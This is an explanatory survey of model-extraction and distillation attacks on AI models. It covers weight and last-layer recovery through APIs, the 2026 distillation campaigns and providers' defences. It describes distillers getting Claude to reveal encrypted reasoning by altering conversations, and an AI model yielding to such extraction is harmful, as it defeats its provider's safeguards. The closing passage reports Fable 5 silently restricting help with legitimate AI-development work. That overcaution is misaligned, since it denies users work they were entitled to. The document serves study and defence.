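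Rounding errors also build up. An error of 10⁻⁶ in the first layer could grow to 10⁻⁴ in the second and make the third unrecoverable, so the attack includes a step that doubles the number of correct bits. The attack assumes that the attacker knows the architecture, can submit any numbers as input and receives the complete output of a network computed with 64-bit precision.

Canales-Martínez, Chavez-Saab and colleagues (2023), in *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, removed the exhaustive search for neurons' signs. Their method changes the input slightly in a direction that affects one neuron much more than the others. The change reaches the output only if that neuron is active, because ReLU blocks it otherwise. Other neurons add noise, so the attack repeats the test at 200 inputs. The running time grows polynomially with the number of neurons instead of exponentially.

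The method took 32 minutes on a 256-core computer to find all 2,048 signs in a network with eight hidden layers of 256 neurons each. The experiment recovered only the signs, although later papers sometimes describe it as the extraction of a network with 1.2 million weights. When Foerster and colleagues combined the steps of finding the weights and finding the signs in 2024, the weights took most of the time, on networks with at most 100 hidden neurons.

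### Working from labels alone

An image classifier may return only a label such as "dog" or "car", which hides the slopes. *Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2024) describes the first attack that works from such labels alone. It recovered a network with 100,000 weights in several hours on one processor core. Weight counts can mislead, because even four neurons have 100,000 weights if each has 25,000 inputs. The test networks had no more than four hidden neurons, and the attack still had to guess the signs.

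*Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting* (Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack that finds where neurons cross zero from the shape of the decision boundary, the set of inputs where the two highest logits are equal. The boundary is flat as long as no neuron crosses zero, and it usually bends where one does. The attacker finds a point where the label flips, follows the boundary until it bends, and uses the angles to calculate the neuron's weights. Another test then determines their sign.

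| Attack | Output the attacker sees | Hidden layers of the largest networks | Weights and biases | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and colleagues, 2020 | Full value | 128 neurons | About 100,000 | All, with about 3 million queries |
| Carlini and colleagues, 2020 | Full value | 40 and 20 neurons | About 4,000 | All, with about 370,000 queries |
| Canales-Martínez and colleagues, 2023 | Full value | Eight of 256 | About 1.2 million | Signs only |
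| Foerster and colleagues, 2024 | Full value | Two of 50 | 7,650 | All |
| Carlini and colleagues, 2024 | Label only | Three of 256, one of 64 | 935,370 | All |

The 2020 copies were extremely precise. On the network with about 100,000 weights, the worst error for any input was about 3 × 10⁻⁸.

A later paper, *Navigating the Deep* (2025), states that nobody had recovered weights beyond the third layer, which is hard to reconcile with the four-layer result in the table. It attributes the difficulty of recovering deeper layers to equations that don't determine all of a neuron's weights and to kinks that belong to other layers. It also reports better recovery of a fourth layer.

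*Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (Ito, Miura and Todo, 2025) examines neurons that are almost always active and so rarely produce a kink. Canales-Martínez and colleagues had found none in their trained networks, and expected the next layer to absorb them with little loss. Ito and colleagues reply that in the label-only setting, a single such neuron can stop the attack, and ignoring it causes a substantial error. Catching the neuron as it switches off becomes exponentially harder with depth, so label-only extraction does not always run in polynomial time. Ito and colleagues propose recovering weights across layers as a workaround. *Normal Alignment* (2026) claims to recover all signs exactly in polynomial time from labels alone, but correct signs help little if the attacker never finds the neuron.

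### Smooth functions and unknown designs

Most language models use smooth functions instead of ReLU, so they have no kinks. *Delving into Cryptanalytic Extraction of PReLU Neural Networks* (2025) extends the attack only to another function with a sharp bend, but newer work uses different properties. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Isolated Bias-Free GLU Feed-Forward Blocks by Antipodal Separation* (2026) attacks a component of many language models that multiplies two results together. With SiLU, a common smooth function defined as SiLU(z) = zσ(z), one unit of such a component computes

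g(x) = SiLU(a·x) × (b·x),

where a and b are its weights. Since σ(z) + σ(−z) = 1, SiLU(z) − SiLU(−z) is simply z. Adding the outputs for x and −x therefore gives

g(x) + g(−x) = (a·x)(b·x),

and the smooth function has disappeared. If a is 2, b is 3 and x is 1, the outputs are 5.28 and 0.72, which add up to 6. A real component adds many such units together, so the attacker must also separate them. "Isolated" in the title is an important condition too, because an API's customers can't feed numbers directly into the middle of a model.

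*Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption* (2026) and *Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting* (2026) drop the assumption that the attacker knows the network's design. *Provably Learning Attention with Queries* (2026) studies how to recover the weights in attention, the part of a language model that combines information from different tokens. It treats a simplified model and claims no immediate practical implications.

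### The last layer of a language model

In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Carlini, Paleka and colleagues explain why the ReLU attacks don't work on commercial language models. Users can submit only tokens, so an attacker can't change an input by a tiny amount. The models are also far larger, return less precise outputs, and contain attention and other parts that the attacks can't handle. The team therefore started with the final layer.

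The last layer of a language model multiplies a vector h by a table of weights W to produce the logits:

z = Wh.

If h has D numbers and the vocabulary has V tokens, W has V rows and D columns. D, the hidden size, is usually several thousand, while V is often 100,000 or more. Every logit vector is a combination of the D columns of W, so the vectors span at most D dimensions, however many prompts the attacker tries.

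Suppose V is 3, D is 2 and the rows of W are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). The third logit is then always the sum of the first two. Two prompts might give the logits (1, 2, 3) and (3, 1, 4). If a third gives (2, 5, 7), it adds no new direction, because it equals 2.6 times the first vector minus 0.2 times the second. The attacker can conclude that the hidden size is 2.

With real models, rounding errors keep the vectors from fitting such a pattern exactly. The attacker puts n logit vectors side by side in a table Q, with n greater than D, and uses singular value decomposition, a standard calculation that writes

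Q = UΣSᵀ.

The singular values of a matrix of the model's outputs measure how much of the data lies along each of a set of perpendicular directions. The number of values before a sudden drop to nearly zero gives an estimate of the model's hidden size. On Pythia-1.4B, which has a hidden size of 2,048, the largest drop came after the 2,047th value. For GPT-2 Small, the method gave 757 instead of 768, because the model effectively uses only 757 of its dimensions.

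The same calculation also recovers W, up to a point. Q equals WH, where the columns of H are the hidden vectors for each prompt. If only the D large singular values are kept, UΣ spans the same space as the columns of W, so

UΣ = WG

for some invertible table G with D rows and columns. The attacker can't determine G from the logits, because (WG)(G⁻¹h) = Wh for any choice of it.

### Getting logits from an API

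Commercial APIs did not return complete logit vectors, but in early 2024 OpenAI's returned the log-probabilities of the top five tokens and let users add a number, the logit bias, to chosen logits. Adding a large bias B to token i brings it into the top five. The log-probabilities y of token i and of a reference token R both contain the same normalising term, which cancels when the attacker subtracts one from the other:

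z_i − z_R = y_i − y_R − B.

If B is 10 and token i's log-probability is 3 higher than the reference token's, its original logit was 7 lower than the reference token's. One query can cover four tokens, and the attacker repeats this for the rest of the vocabulary and for many prompts. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (2025) proves that these differences determine the final hidden vector up to a linear transformation.

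With OpenAI's permission, Carlini and colleagues tested five of its models. The company confirmed that all five hidden sizes were correct.

| OpenAI model | Hidden size | Cost of finding the size | Cost of recovering W |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
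| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

The team recovered W only for ada and babbage. With the best choice of G, the typical error was at most 0.0007 per weight, compared with about 0.02 for random weights in the team's tests on open models. The team deleted the data afterwards.

Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, independently found the same weakness. They collected nearly 6,000 outputs from gpt-3.5-turbo for under $1,000 and found that the singular values dropped between positions 4,600 and 4,650. They estimated the true hidden size at 4,096, because designers usually choose powers of two and faulty outputs would make the model look wider. The argument is plausible but not conclusive, since babbage-002's size of 1,536 isn't a power of two. OpenAI asked the other team not to publish its figure, so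 outsiders can't check the estimate.

### One layer and a whole model

None of this work shows that an attacker can recover the full weights of a frontier model from its API. In LLaMA 7B, which has a hidden size of 4,096 and a vocabulary of 32,000, the last layer has about 131 million weights, roughly 2 per cent of the model's total. Carlini and colleagues see no obvious way to continue to the layer before it, because the earlier computation is nonlinear. K2-Horizon's largest model has about 400,000 times as many weights as the largest ReLU network in the table above. *A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (2025) calls complete recovery impractical for models with billions of weights.

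Carlini and colleagues also found no immediate practical use for the stolen layer. The hidden size gives a rough idea of how large a model is. Finlayson and colleagues inferred from gpt-3.5-turbo's hidden size of 4,096 that it uses around 7 billion weights per token, as most known models with that hidden size do. This estimate might interest a competitor, but it would not enable them to run the model.

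If the operator stores W in quantized form, an attacker might be able to determine G, because almost every choice of G would produce weights that the quantized format doesn't allow. Finding the right G is very hard in general, though particular cases could be easier.

### After the providers restricted their APIs

OpenAI and Google changed their APIs in response. According to *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access*, by Ellis, Wang and colleagues (2026), most commercial providers now return no more than the log-probability of the generated token, and no longer allow logit bias. These restrictions block the 2024 attacks, but Ellis and colleagues designed another, NightVision, that estimates the hidden size despite them.

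NightVision sends thousands of prompts made of unusual character sequences, which leave the model very uncertain about the next token. It repeats each prompt up to a million times, so different tokens appear by chance, each with its log-probability. The attacker keeps the tokens that appeared for every prompt in a large group, arranges their log-probabilities in a matrix, and looks for the change in its spectrum that indicates the hidden size.

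On 32 open models with up to 30 billion weights, the estimate was off by 23 per cent on average. It was exact for four models and within 10 per cent for twelve, but the worst errors were between 49 and 64 per cent. A typical attack used 400 billion tokens, which would cost $400,000 at $1 per million tokens. The attack needed 12 to 190 times as many tokens as the 2024 attack for comparable accuracy, and it does not recover any weights.

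NightVision also estimates the number of layers from response times. For very long prompts, the time is roughly

T = βLℓ²D + α,

where L is the number of layers, ℓ the length of the prompt, and α and β are constants that the attacker measures on known models. Given the right hidden size, the estimates of depth and total size were off by about 50 per cent for models with at least 3 billion weights. Ellis and colleagues have not tested the timing method across varied serving systems, so it may do worse against a commercial API, where other customers' traffic also affects response times.

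### What the defences cost honest users

Removing logit bias did the most to stop recovery of the last layer, but customers used logit bias to ban unwanted words, keep output in a required format and imitate fine-tuning. Carlini and colleagues suggest replacing it with a list of forbidden tokens, which would still let customers ban words but would block the attack. A milder option is to allow either logit bias or log-probabilities in a query, but not both. An attacker can still find each logit by adjusting the bias until the token becomes the model's first choice, but the attack becomes about ten times as expensive. That would have added little protection for a model as cheap to attack as ada.

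Restricting outputs also makes a provider harder to check. Finlayson and colleagues point out that the space of a model's outputs changes when the provider updates the model's last layer, so customers with full outputs could detect unannounced changes. They argue that providers should keep the features that expose these outputs for that reason.

Rounding probably affects honest users the least, as few applications need more than two or three decimals. It interferes with attacks that measure slopes, because if the slope is 6 and the inputs are 0.0001 apart, the output changes by only 0.0006. But the label-only attacks need almost no output precision if the attacker can choose inputs very precisely. Accepting only ordinary image files, which have 256 levels per colour, prevents such fine steps and may protect a service better than rounding. Kurian and Aysu proposed training a network to resist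 extraction, but *Breaking TraintoDefend via Adaptive Neuron Clustering in Cryptanalytic Model Extraction* (2026) describes an attack that defeats their method.

Enough random noise in the logits would stop the last-layer attack but would also make the model's answers worse. If the noise is new each time, an attacker can repeat a query 100 times and average the results, which reduces the noise tenfold. The operator can hide the hidden size with less harm to the answers by adding extra columns to W and filling the matching positions in h with small random numbers. Carlini and colleagues used this method to make GPT-2 Small appear to have 1,024 dimensions instead of 768, with little effect on its predictions.

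A general limit on queries affects large customers as much as attackers. The 2020 attack on 100,000 weights needed about 3 million queries. Under a limit of 10,000 queries a day per account, an attacker would need 300 days with one account but only ten with 30 accounts. A popular application might exceed the same limit by midday. A narrower rule could cap the number of logit-bias queries for any one prompt. To enforce it against an attacker with several accounts, the provider would have to keep and compare all its customers' prompts, which raises privacy problems.

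Monitoring has the same privacy drawback but leaves ordinary users' outputs unchanged. NightVision should be easy to notice because it sends strings of mixed Braille, emoji and Hebrew up to a million times each, which few honest customers do. Subtler attacks are harder to catch, and Carlini and colleagues note that attackers have often evaded earlier systems for detecting suspicious queries.

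## Copying capabilities by distillation

Distillation, which trains a student model on a teacher's answers, can copy the teacher's abilities without recovering any of its weights. The API restrictions that blocked the 2024 attacks on the last layer do little to prevent distillation, because the student can learn from the text that any paying customer receives.

Distillation is a standard technique with many accepted uses. Google, for example, distils its large Gemini models into the faster and cheaper Gemini Flash, as Helen Toner notes in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2026). Toner, who heads a technology policy centre at Georgetown University and used to sit on OpenAI's board, adds that academics often distil commercial models for research, and that companies mostly accept this as long as the student model won't compete with them. *Adversarial Distillation*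 (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, distinguishes authorised distillation from adversarial distillation, in which the teacher model's owner has not agreed to the training. The training itself can be identical in both.

### Learning from a teacher's text

The student trains on the teacher's text as it would on any other text. For a prompt x and a teacher's answer made up of tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, its loss is

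L = −Σ_t log p(y_t | x, y_before t),

where p is the probability that the student gives to the teacher's next token after reading the prompt and the teacher's earlier tokens.

The student can learn the teacher's probabilities without ever seeing them. Suppose the teacher answers a question "yes" 70 per cent of the time and "no" the rest. If the student gives "yes" a probability of p, its average loss over many sampled answers is

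−0.7 log p − 0.3 log(1 − p),

which is lowest when p is 0.7. A provider that hides its logits therefore forces the copier to collect more samples but doesn't stop the copying. The student learns to match the teacher only on the kinds of prompts in the collection, and its own size limits how closely it can do so.

Many recent models write out their working before they answer. These reasoning traces teach a student more than the final answers do. Take the question "What is 17 × 24?" If the data contain only the answer, 408, and the student gives that answer a probability of 0.02, its loss is 3.9. Training raises the probability of 408, but the student may simply memorise it. A trace might instead say that 17 × 20 is 340, that 17 × 4 is 68, and that the two add up to 408. Suppose the student gives these steps probabilities of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9, each after reading the steps before it. The loss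 is now

0.69 + 0.51 + 0.11 = 1.31,

and the student already has a 27 per cent chance of writing the whole solution. Each step is something it can nearly do, and the same steps are useful for other multiplications. Traces of harder problems also show when the teacher checks its work or gives up on an approach, which a final answer leaves out.

Early results with imitation were disappointing. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Arnav Gudibande and colleagues fine-tuned open models on ChatGPT's answers. Human raters at first found the imitations nearly as good as the original, but tests of knowledge and ability showed little improvement except on tasks that the copied data covered well. The imitations had mostly picked up ChatGPT's style. Two projects in 2025 got better results with reasoning traces. The s1 project fine-tuned an open Qwen model on a small, carefully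 chosen set of hard questions with traces from one of Google's models, which made it much better at competition mathematics. DeepSeek fine-tuned smaller Qwen and Llama models on the output of its R1 model, and one of them outperformed a model of the same size that DeepSeek had trained directly with reinforcement learning. The open models of 2025 were also stronger to begin with, so the traces don't account for all of the difference from the earlier results.

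### From imitation to reinforcement learning

Imitation alone should not produce a student better than its teacher, because the loss is lowest when the student behaves like the teacher. Reinforcement learning does not have this limit, and the think tank CNAS (2026) describes how the two methods combine. After fine-tuning on good examples, a model tries difficult problems and receives a reward for each one it solves. A better-prepared model solves more problems, so it has more successes to learn from.

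Fine-tuning on a teacher's traces can help a model learn much more from its own attempts at a problem. If a model has a 0.1 per cent chance of solving a problem and makes 16 attempts, it has only a 1.6 per cent chance of succeeding at least once, so it usually earns no reward and learns nothing. If fine-tuning raises its chance to 10 per cent per attempt, at least one of the 16 will succeed 81 per cent of the time, and the model can then improve by learning from its successes. CNAS considers this the main reason adversarial distillation works so well.

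A teacher can also write practice problems for the student, grade its answers or clean up training data from elsewhere. These jobs don't require the student to copy the teacher's text, but they replace work that human experts or a developer's own models would otherwise do. A student may even acquire traits that no reader could find in the data, as the experiments on subliminal learning showed for models with the same starting weights.

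### The campaigns of 2026

On 12 February 2026, OpenAI wrote to a committee of the US House of Representatives about Chinese companies that were copying its models. Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* quotes the letter, in which OpenAI accuses DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride" on American work and describes networks of unauthorised resellers. Google published a report the same day. In one campaign it described, someone sent Gemini more than 100,000 prompts to copy its reasoning in languages other than English.

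On 23 February 2026, Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, published *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*. It accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic attributed about four-fifths of the exchanges to MiniMax. It said that when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

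Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China. According to the company, the laboratories used proxy services, which open large numbers of accounts under false identities and resell access to them. One service ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the distillation traffic with requests from unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned one account, another took its place.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) attributes further campaigns to seven Chinese laboratories. The largest was by Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models. Lawfare reported that Anthropic had already described an Alibaba campaign in a letter to American lawmakers. The table lists all the figures that Anthropic gave for named laboratories. The last column shows exchanges per day, counting May to July as 92 full days.

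| Laboratory and disclosure | Period | Exchanges | Accounts | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, February | Not given | Over 150,000 | Part of about 24,000 | Unknown |
| Moonshot AI, February | Not given | Over 3.4 million | Hundreds | Unknown |
| MiniMax, February | Not given | Over 13 million | Part of about 24,000 | Unknown |
| Alibaba, earlier letter | 22 April to 5 June | 28.8 million | Over 25,000 | 640,000 |
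| Alibaba, September | May to July | Over 151 million | Over 3,500 at the peak | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot AI, September | May to July | Over 23 million | 5,380 in one ten-day operation | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek, September | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | Not given | 860,000 |
| Zhipu, September | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 273 in one ten-day operation | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi, September | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | Over 1,500 | 20,000 |

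The totals cover different periods, so they are a poor guide to which laboratory was most active. Alibaba's September total is 12 times DeepSeek's, but its daily average is only about twice as high. The two Alibaba figures cover overlapping periods and shouldn't be added together. If Anthropic counted both the same way, at least 122 million exchanges took place after 5 June, or about 2.2 million a day. That is possible, since Anthropic reports a peak of nearly 3 million, but it may also have later attributed more traffic to Alibaba.

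The number of exchanges can also differ from the number of training examples. Anthropic attributed 3 million exchanges over ten days in June to Zhipu, which also trades as Z.ai. Zhipu used most of them to clean data it had already collected. Laboratories can also obtain exchanges that don't appear in these counts. SenseTime, another Chinese company, bought transcripts from data vendors, who got them from services that logged their users' conversations with Claude. According to Anthropic, MiniMax used a shell company to set up its own proxy service, which offered only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models.

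### Customers who got Claude instead

Anthropic's September report also alleges that two companies served Claude's answers as their own. Over ten days, Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude and returned the answers to people who thought they were using Kimi. It saved at least some of these exchanges for training. DeepSeek did the same with selected requests from people who used its models through certain coding tools.

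Xiaomi, the electronics company, reportedly answered its customers with its own MiMo model, but saved their sessions and later ran them through Claude to produce training data. Anthropic suspects that Xiaomi offered a free trial of MiMo partly to collect such sessions, because most of this traffic to Claude began just as the trial was ending. The timing would also fit if Xiaomi decided only afterwards to use the data.

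The requests contained customers' data. Anthropic found live passwords for a Russian government database, internal code from Chinese companies, and surveillance footage that a user with likely links to the Chinese military had asked Kimi to analyse. The people affected probably didn't know that an American company was receiving their files.

Outsiders could have tested part of this allegation while the forwarding was happening. Moonshot publishes the weights of Kimi K3, so an auditor could have used the tests for hosted models described earlier to compare the service's answers with those of a local copy. The auditor would have needed a test designed for partial substitution, since Anthropic doesn't claim that Moonshot forwarded every request.

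### The evidence and the replies

Anthropic attributes the campaigns with "high confidence". For those it disclosed in February, it matched internet addresses, request metadata and shared infrastructure, and in some cases other companies had seen the same actors. Some metadata matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff, and Anthropic traced the DeepSeek accounts to specific researchers. In MiniMax's case, the timing also fitted the company's public product plans. Investigators normally use this kind of evidence, but Anthropic has published only descriptions of it, not the records. Its September report lists domains and network addresses from a fraud case so that others can look for them, but none from the distillation cases.

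The US government has made similar accusations. On 23 April, Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, sent federal agencies a memorandum (NSTM-4) about "industrial-scale" campaigns run mostly from China. According to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*, he promised to share intelligence with American AI companies and help them develop defences. TechRadar's *‘Extraction and distillation’* reported that a State Department cable then named DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax.

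On 8 September, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued a joint advisory, AA26-251A, summarised in WaterISAC's *China-Based AI Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). The agencies accused six companies: DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. Anthropic's report omits StepFun but includes Xiaomi and SenseTime, which the advisory does not name. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* quotes the agencies' view that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness". This is a weaker claim than state direction, or than the tacit encouragement described in CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*.

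The agencies also listed the American models that each company had targeted, but some details in the published accounts of these lists are questionable. According to CyberScoop, DeepSeek used Grok 4, among other models, to produce training data for R1. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, six months before Grok 4 came out, so this could only be true of a later version of R1. CyberScoop also reports that Moonshot distilled 18 American models, including Anthropic's Fable 5. Anthropic writes that only one of its distillation cases involved its Fable or Mythos models, and the only such attempt it describes is Zhipu's. The agencies may have other evidence, but Anthropic's account does not clearly support the claim about Moonshot and Fable 5.

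China's Ministry of Commerce called the American claims "groundless and legally unsound", according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026). Chinese embassy spokesman Liu Chang described them as a deliberate attack on China's AI development. The Next Web reports that none of the six companies responded to requests for comment. Without a detailed denial or independent access to the records, the public has to rely on the accusers' accounts. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each report seeing such activity on their own services, so it is hard to doubt that large-scale distillation took place. The exact totals and the Chinese government's role are much less certain.

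### How much distillation explains

The agencies say distillation is "the core, not merely a supplement" of how these companies develop AI. Toner disagreed in her April testimony, telling the senators that distillation clearly helps but is unlikely to be the only or even the main reason Chinese developers can follow American ones so closely. In her view, Chinese researchers are innovative, and companies can also gain from hacking, insiders and staff who change jobs. Distillation can replace or speed up some stages of training, but a developer still needs chips, a base model and people who know how to use the data.

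If each of Alibaba's 151 million exchanges contained 1,000 tokens, they would total 151 billion tokens, less than 1 per cent of the 17 trillion on which the largest K2-Horizon model trained. With 10,000 tokens each, which is plausible for long coding sessions, the share would be about 9 per cent. So the exchanges could not replace web text in pretraining. Fine-tuning needs far less data, and even a small fraction of the exchanges would be a lot of data for that purpose. Anthropic says its own experiments produced significant gains from fewer exchanges than the laboratories collected, but its report gives no figures from those experiments.

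The agencies say DeepSeek's often-quoted training cost figure of about $5.6 million excludes the cost of data from distillation. An article on Just Security, a law and policy site, likewise argues that China's efficiency gains did not come from engineering alone. But the $5.6 million figure was never a full account of DeepSeek's costs, so the omission doesn't show how much distillation contributed. Anthropic's February count for DeepSeek was 150,000 exchanges, less than 1 per cent of the total for the three laboratories. The count covers only the Claude traffic that Anthropic caught. Those exchanges could still have been useful for fine-tuning, but they can't account for the base model.

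According to Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026), Kratsios conceded in NSTM-4 that the copies do not match the full capabilities of the American originals, although foreign companies can sell them for less. He also called distillation a "fragile" foundation, since better detection could cut off the supply of data. The copies could still do real commercial damage, because a slightly worse but much cheaper model can take many customers. But these limits are harder to reconcile with the idea that a copier gets the whole benefit of an American laboratory's research.

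The dispute is difficult to settle from outside. The best test would be to train the same model with and without the distilled data, but only the accused laboratories could do that with their own models and data. Benchmark scores can't separate the contribution of distillation from that of better algorithms or more chips. For example, The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* reports Anthropic's claim that Zhipu used cyber skills extracted from American models to develop GLM-5.3, which a US government centre rated the most capable at hacking of any model with public weights. Anthropic observed Zhipu collecting such data, but it hasn't shown how much worse GLM-5.3 would have been without it.

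Anthropic also has an interest in the answer. It supports American restrictions on chip exports to China, and it argues that distillation makes those restrictions look less effective than they are. It adds that large-scale distillation needs advanced chips, so the restrictions also limit copying. Its concern about safety is somewhat separate from its position on exports. Safeguards against misuse don't automatically pass from teacher to student, and a developer that publishes a distilled model's weights can't take them back.

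### The accusers' own training data

Critics point out that the American companies trained their models on other people's work without permission. Computer Weekly notes that Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over more than seven million pirated books, and that music publishers are suing it for $3 billion over songs. OpenAI faces a dozen copyright cases in New York. Anthropic argued in its defence against an earlier suit that no developer could license enough text to train a model like Claude at any price. Computer Weekly asked Anthropic, OpenAI and Google how the Chinese companies' conduct differed from their own, but none had replied by publication.

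The comparison weakens the companies' moral case, particularly when Google calls distillation a form of intellectual property theft, but it doesn't affect whether the campaigns took place or how well they worked. The legal questions also differ. The lawsuits against American companies are largely about copyright and whether training counts as fair use. According to Toner, the distillation campaigns broke the providers' terms of service, which is a matter of contract, and some could also amount to taking trade secrets by improper means. Using fake identities and stolen payment cards is a separate wrong, even if a court allows training on a model's answers.

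### Finding the copiers

No single request has to look suspicious. Moonshot's 300,000 forwarded requests, spread over 5,380 accounts and ten days, averaged fewer than six per account per day. Ordinary software developers send many more, so a usage limit per account would have caught those developers first.

Anthropic looks for links between accounts, such as shared payment methods, coordinated timing and many slightly different versions of the same prompt. It tries to trace a group of proxy accounts to one organisation and ban the whole group, because banning accounts one at a time achieves little. It may also ask users it suspects to prove their identity. The company has tightened its checks on accounts for students, security researchers and start-ups, which proxy services had often exploited.

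Classifiers, models trained to recognise distillation attempts, examine the requests themselves. If one detects an attempt with enough confidence, Anthropic blocks the request and bans the account. Toner warns that measures like these are likely to flag some legitimate activity too. She recommends that the government concentrate on support that also counters other threats, for example by sharing intelligence and helping companies monitor misuse.

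### Reasoning bound to its conversation

Because reasoning traces are the most valuable training data, providers try to keep them hidden. Claude shows users a summary of its reasoning, which is less useful for training a student model. But in a long conversation the model needs its earlier reasoning to continue, and customers' software has to send it back with each new message, so Anthropic returns the reasoning as encrypted "thinking blocks" that customers can store but not read.

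Distillers found ways to make Claude reveal the contents of encrypted blocks, often by altering the conversation around them. *Preserved thinking* describes Anthropic's response. The API now checks that each block comes back with the same instructions, tools and earlier messages that produced it, and returns an error if anything has changed. On some models, only the account that created a block, or a linked account, can use it, which makes it harder to move stolen transcripts to a new account after a ban.

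Anthropic doesn't publish how the check works, but a standard cryptographic method would suffice. The server could compute

tag = H(secret key, account, earlier conversation, reasoning),

where H is a keyed hash, which only the holder of the secret key can compute. It would attach the tag to the block and recompute it when the block came back. If a distiller had changed a single word of the earlier conversation, the tags would not match and the server would reject the block.

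The conversation check applies to all API accounts on Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. On four other recent models, including Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5, it covers only accounts created since 31 August 2026. Anthropic started with new accounts because it sees the most distillation from them.

In early results reported on 12 October, Anthropic said its new measures had cut the data that distillers could collect by 90 to 99 per cent, according to *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*, a Reuters story in The Straits Times. The company also said that distillers now extract 10 to 100 times fewer reasoning tokens, an equivalent reduction. No outside body has confirmed either figure. Anthropic can count only the extraction it detects, so a distiller who found a new way to hide would make the results look better.

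Some copying may also move to other models. When stronger safeguards on Anthropic's Fable model frustrated Zhipu's attempts to copy its cyber skills, Zhipu's staff switched to the older Opus 4.6 and to another American company's top model, because they thought the safeguards there were weaker. A fall in extraction from one provider therefore doesn't mean that distillation has fallen equally overall. Hiding the traces also doesn't protect the final answers, the finished code or the grades that a teacher model gives to a student model's work.

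### What honest developers pay

Many ordinary applications edit earlier parts of a conversation to shorten old messages, insert reminders or change the tools available to the model. On the affected models and accounts, such edits now cause errors unless the developer changes the software or lets the API drop the reasoning concerned. Dropping it keeps the application running, but Anthropic warns that the model may then produce many more tokens, which the customer pays for. Anthropic has built features that shorten conversations and change tools without failing the check, some still in testing.

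Anthropic puts the false-positive rate of its distillation classifier below 0.1 per cent, so a developer who sends a million legitimate requests could still have up to 1,000 of them blocked. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic resumed charging for certain blocked requests on 24 September. This makes repeated attempts more expensive for distillers, but an honest customer could also pay for a request that Anthropic wrongly blocked. Anthropic says it has also turned away trillions of tokens of traffic and a significant amount of revenue.

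### Answers that make poor lessons

Another kind of defence allows the copier to collect answers but makes them less useful for training. Antidistillation sampling, which Yash Savani and colleagues proposed in 2025, changes how the teacher chooses its tokens. The provider keeps a small model of its own as a stand-in for the unknown student. It then estimates how training on each possible token y would affect that student's loss J on the tasks the provider wants to protect. One step of training on y moves the student's weights by η∇log p(y), so J changes by about

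η(∇J · ∇log p(y)).

Call the part in brackets Δ(y). If it is positive, learning from y makes the student worse. The teacher then picks its next token with a probability proportional to

q(y) × exp(λΔ(y)),

where q(y) is the teacher's normal probability and λ sets the strength of the defence. Suppose two tokens have normal probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, Δ is −1 for the first and 1 for the second, and λ is 0.3. The chance of choosing the second token rises from 40 to 55 per cent. Either token may be perfectly acceptable to a reader, but over many sentences the choices favour text from which the student learns badly.

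A larger λ protects the model better but moves its answers further from what it would normally write, so every customer gets somewhat worse text. How well the method works also depends on how closely the stand-in resembles the real student. Anthropic said in February that it was developing safeguards to make Claude's outputs less useful for distillation without degrading them for legitimate customers, but it hasn't said whether they use a method like this one.

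A provider could limit the harm by altering its answers only for suspected distillers. The American agencies recommend this in their September advisory, and suggest that providers inform legitimate researchers but not the suspects. The Next Web objects that ordinary customers wrongly flagged as distillers would then get worse answers and have no way to know. A scientist or programmer may rely on a subtly wrong answer, whereas an error message lets a developer complain or change provider.

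Anthropic had already tried a silent safeguard for a related purpose. When it launched Fable 5 in June 2026, it limited the model's help with some requests about developing advanced language models without telling the users affected. *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards*, an online essay, argued that no clear line separates such work from other AI research, including safety research. It also noted that Anthropic had an alternative, since flagged requests about cybersecurity, biology and distillation already went openly to a weaker model. Anthropic withdrew the policy within days. In a statement quoted by Willison (2026), it apologised and said that flagged requests would now visibly go to Opus 4.8.

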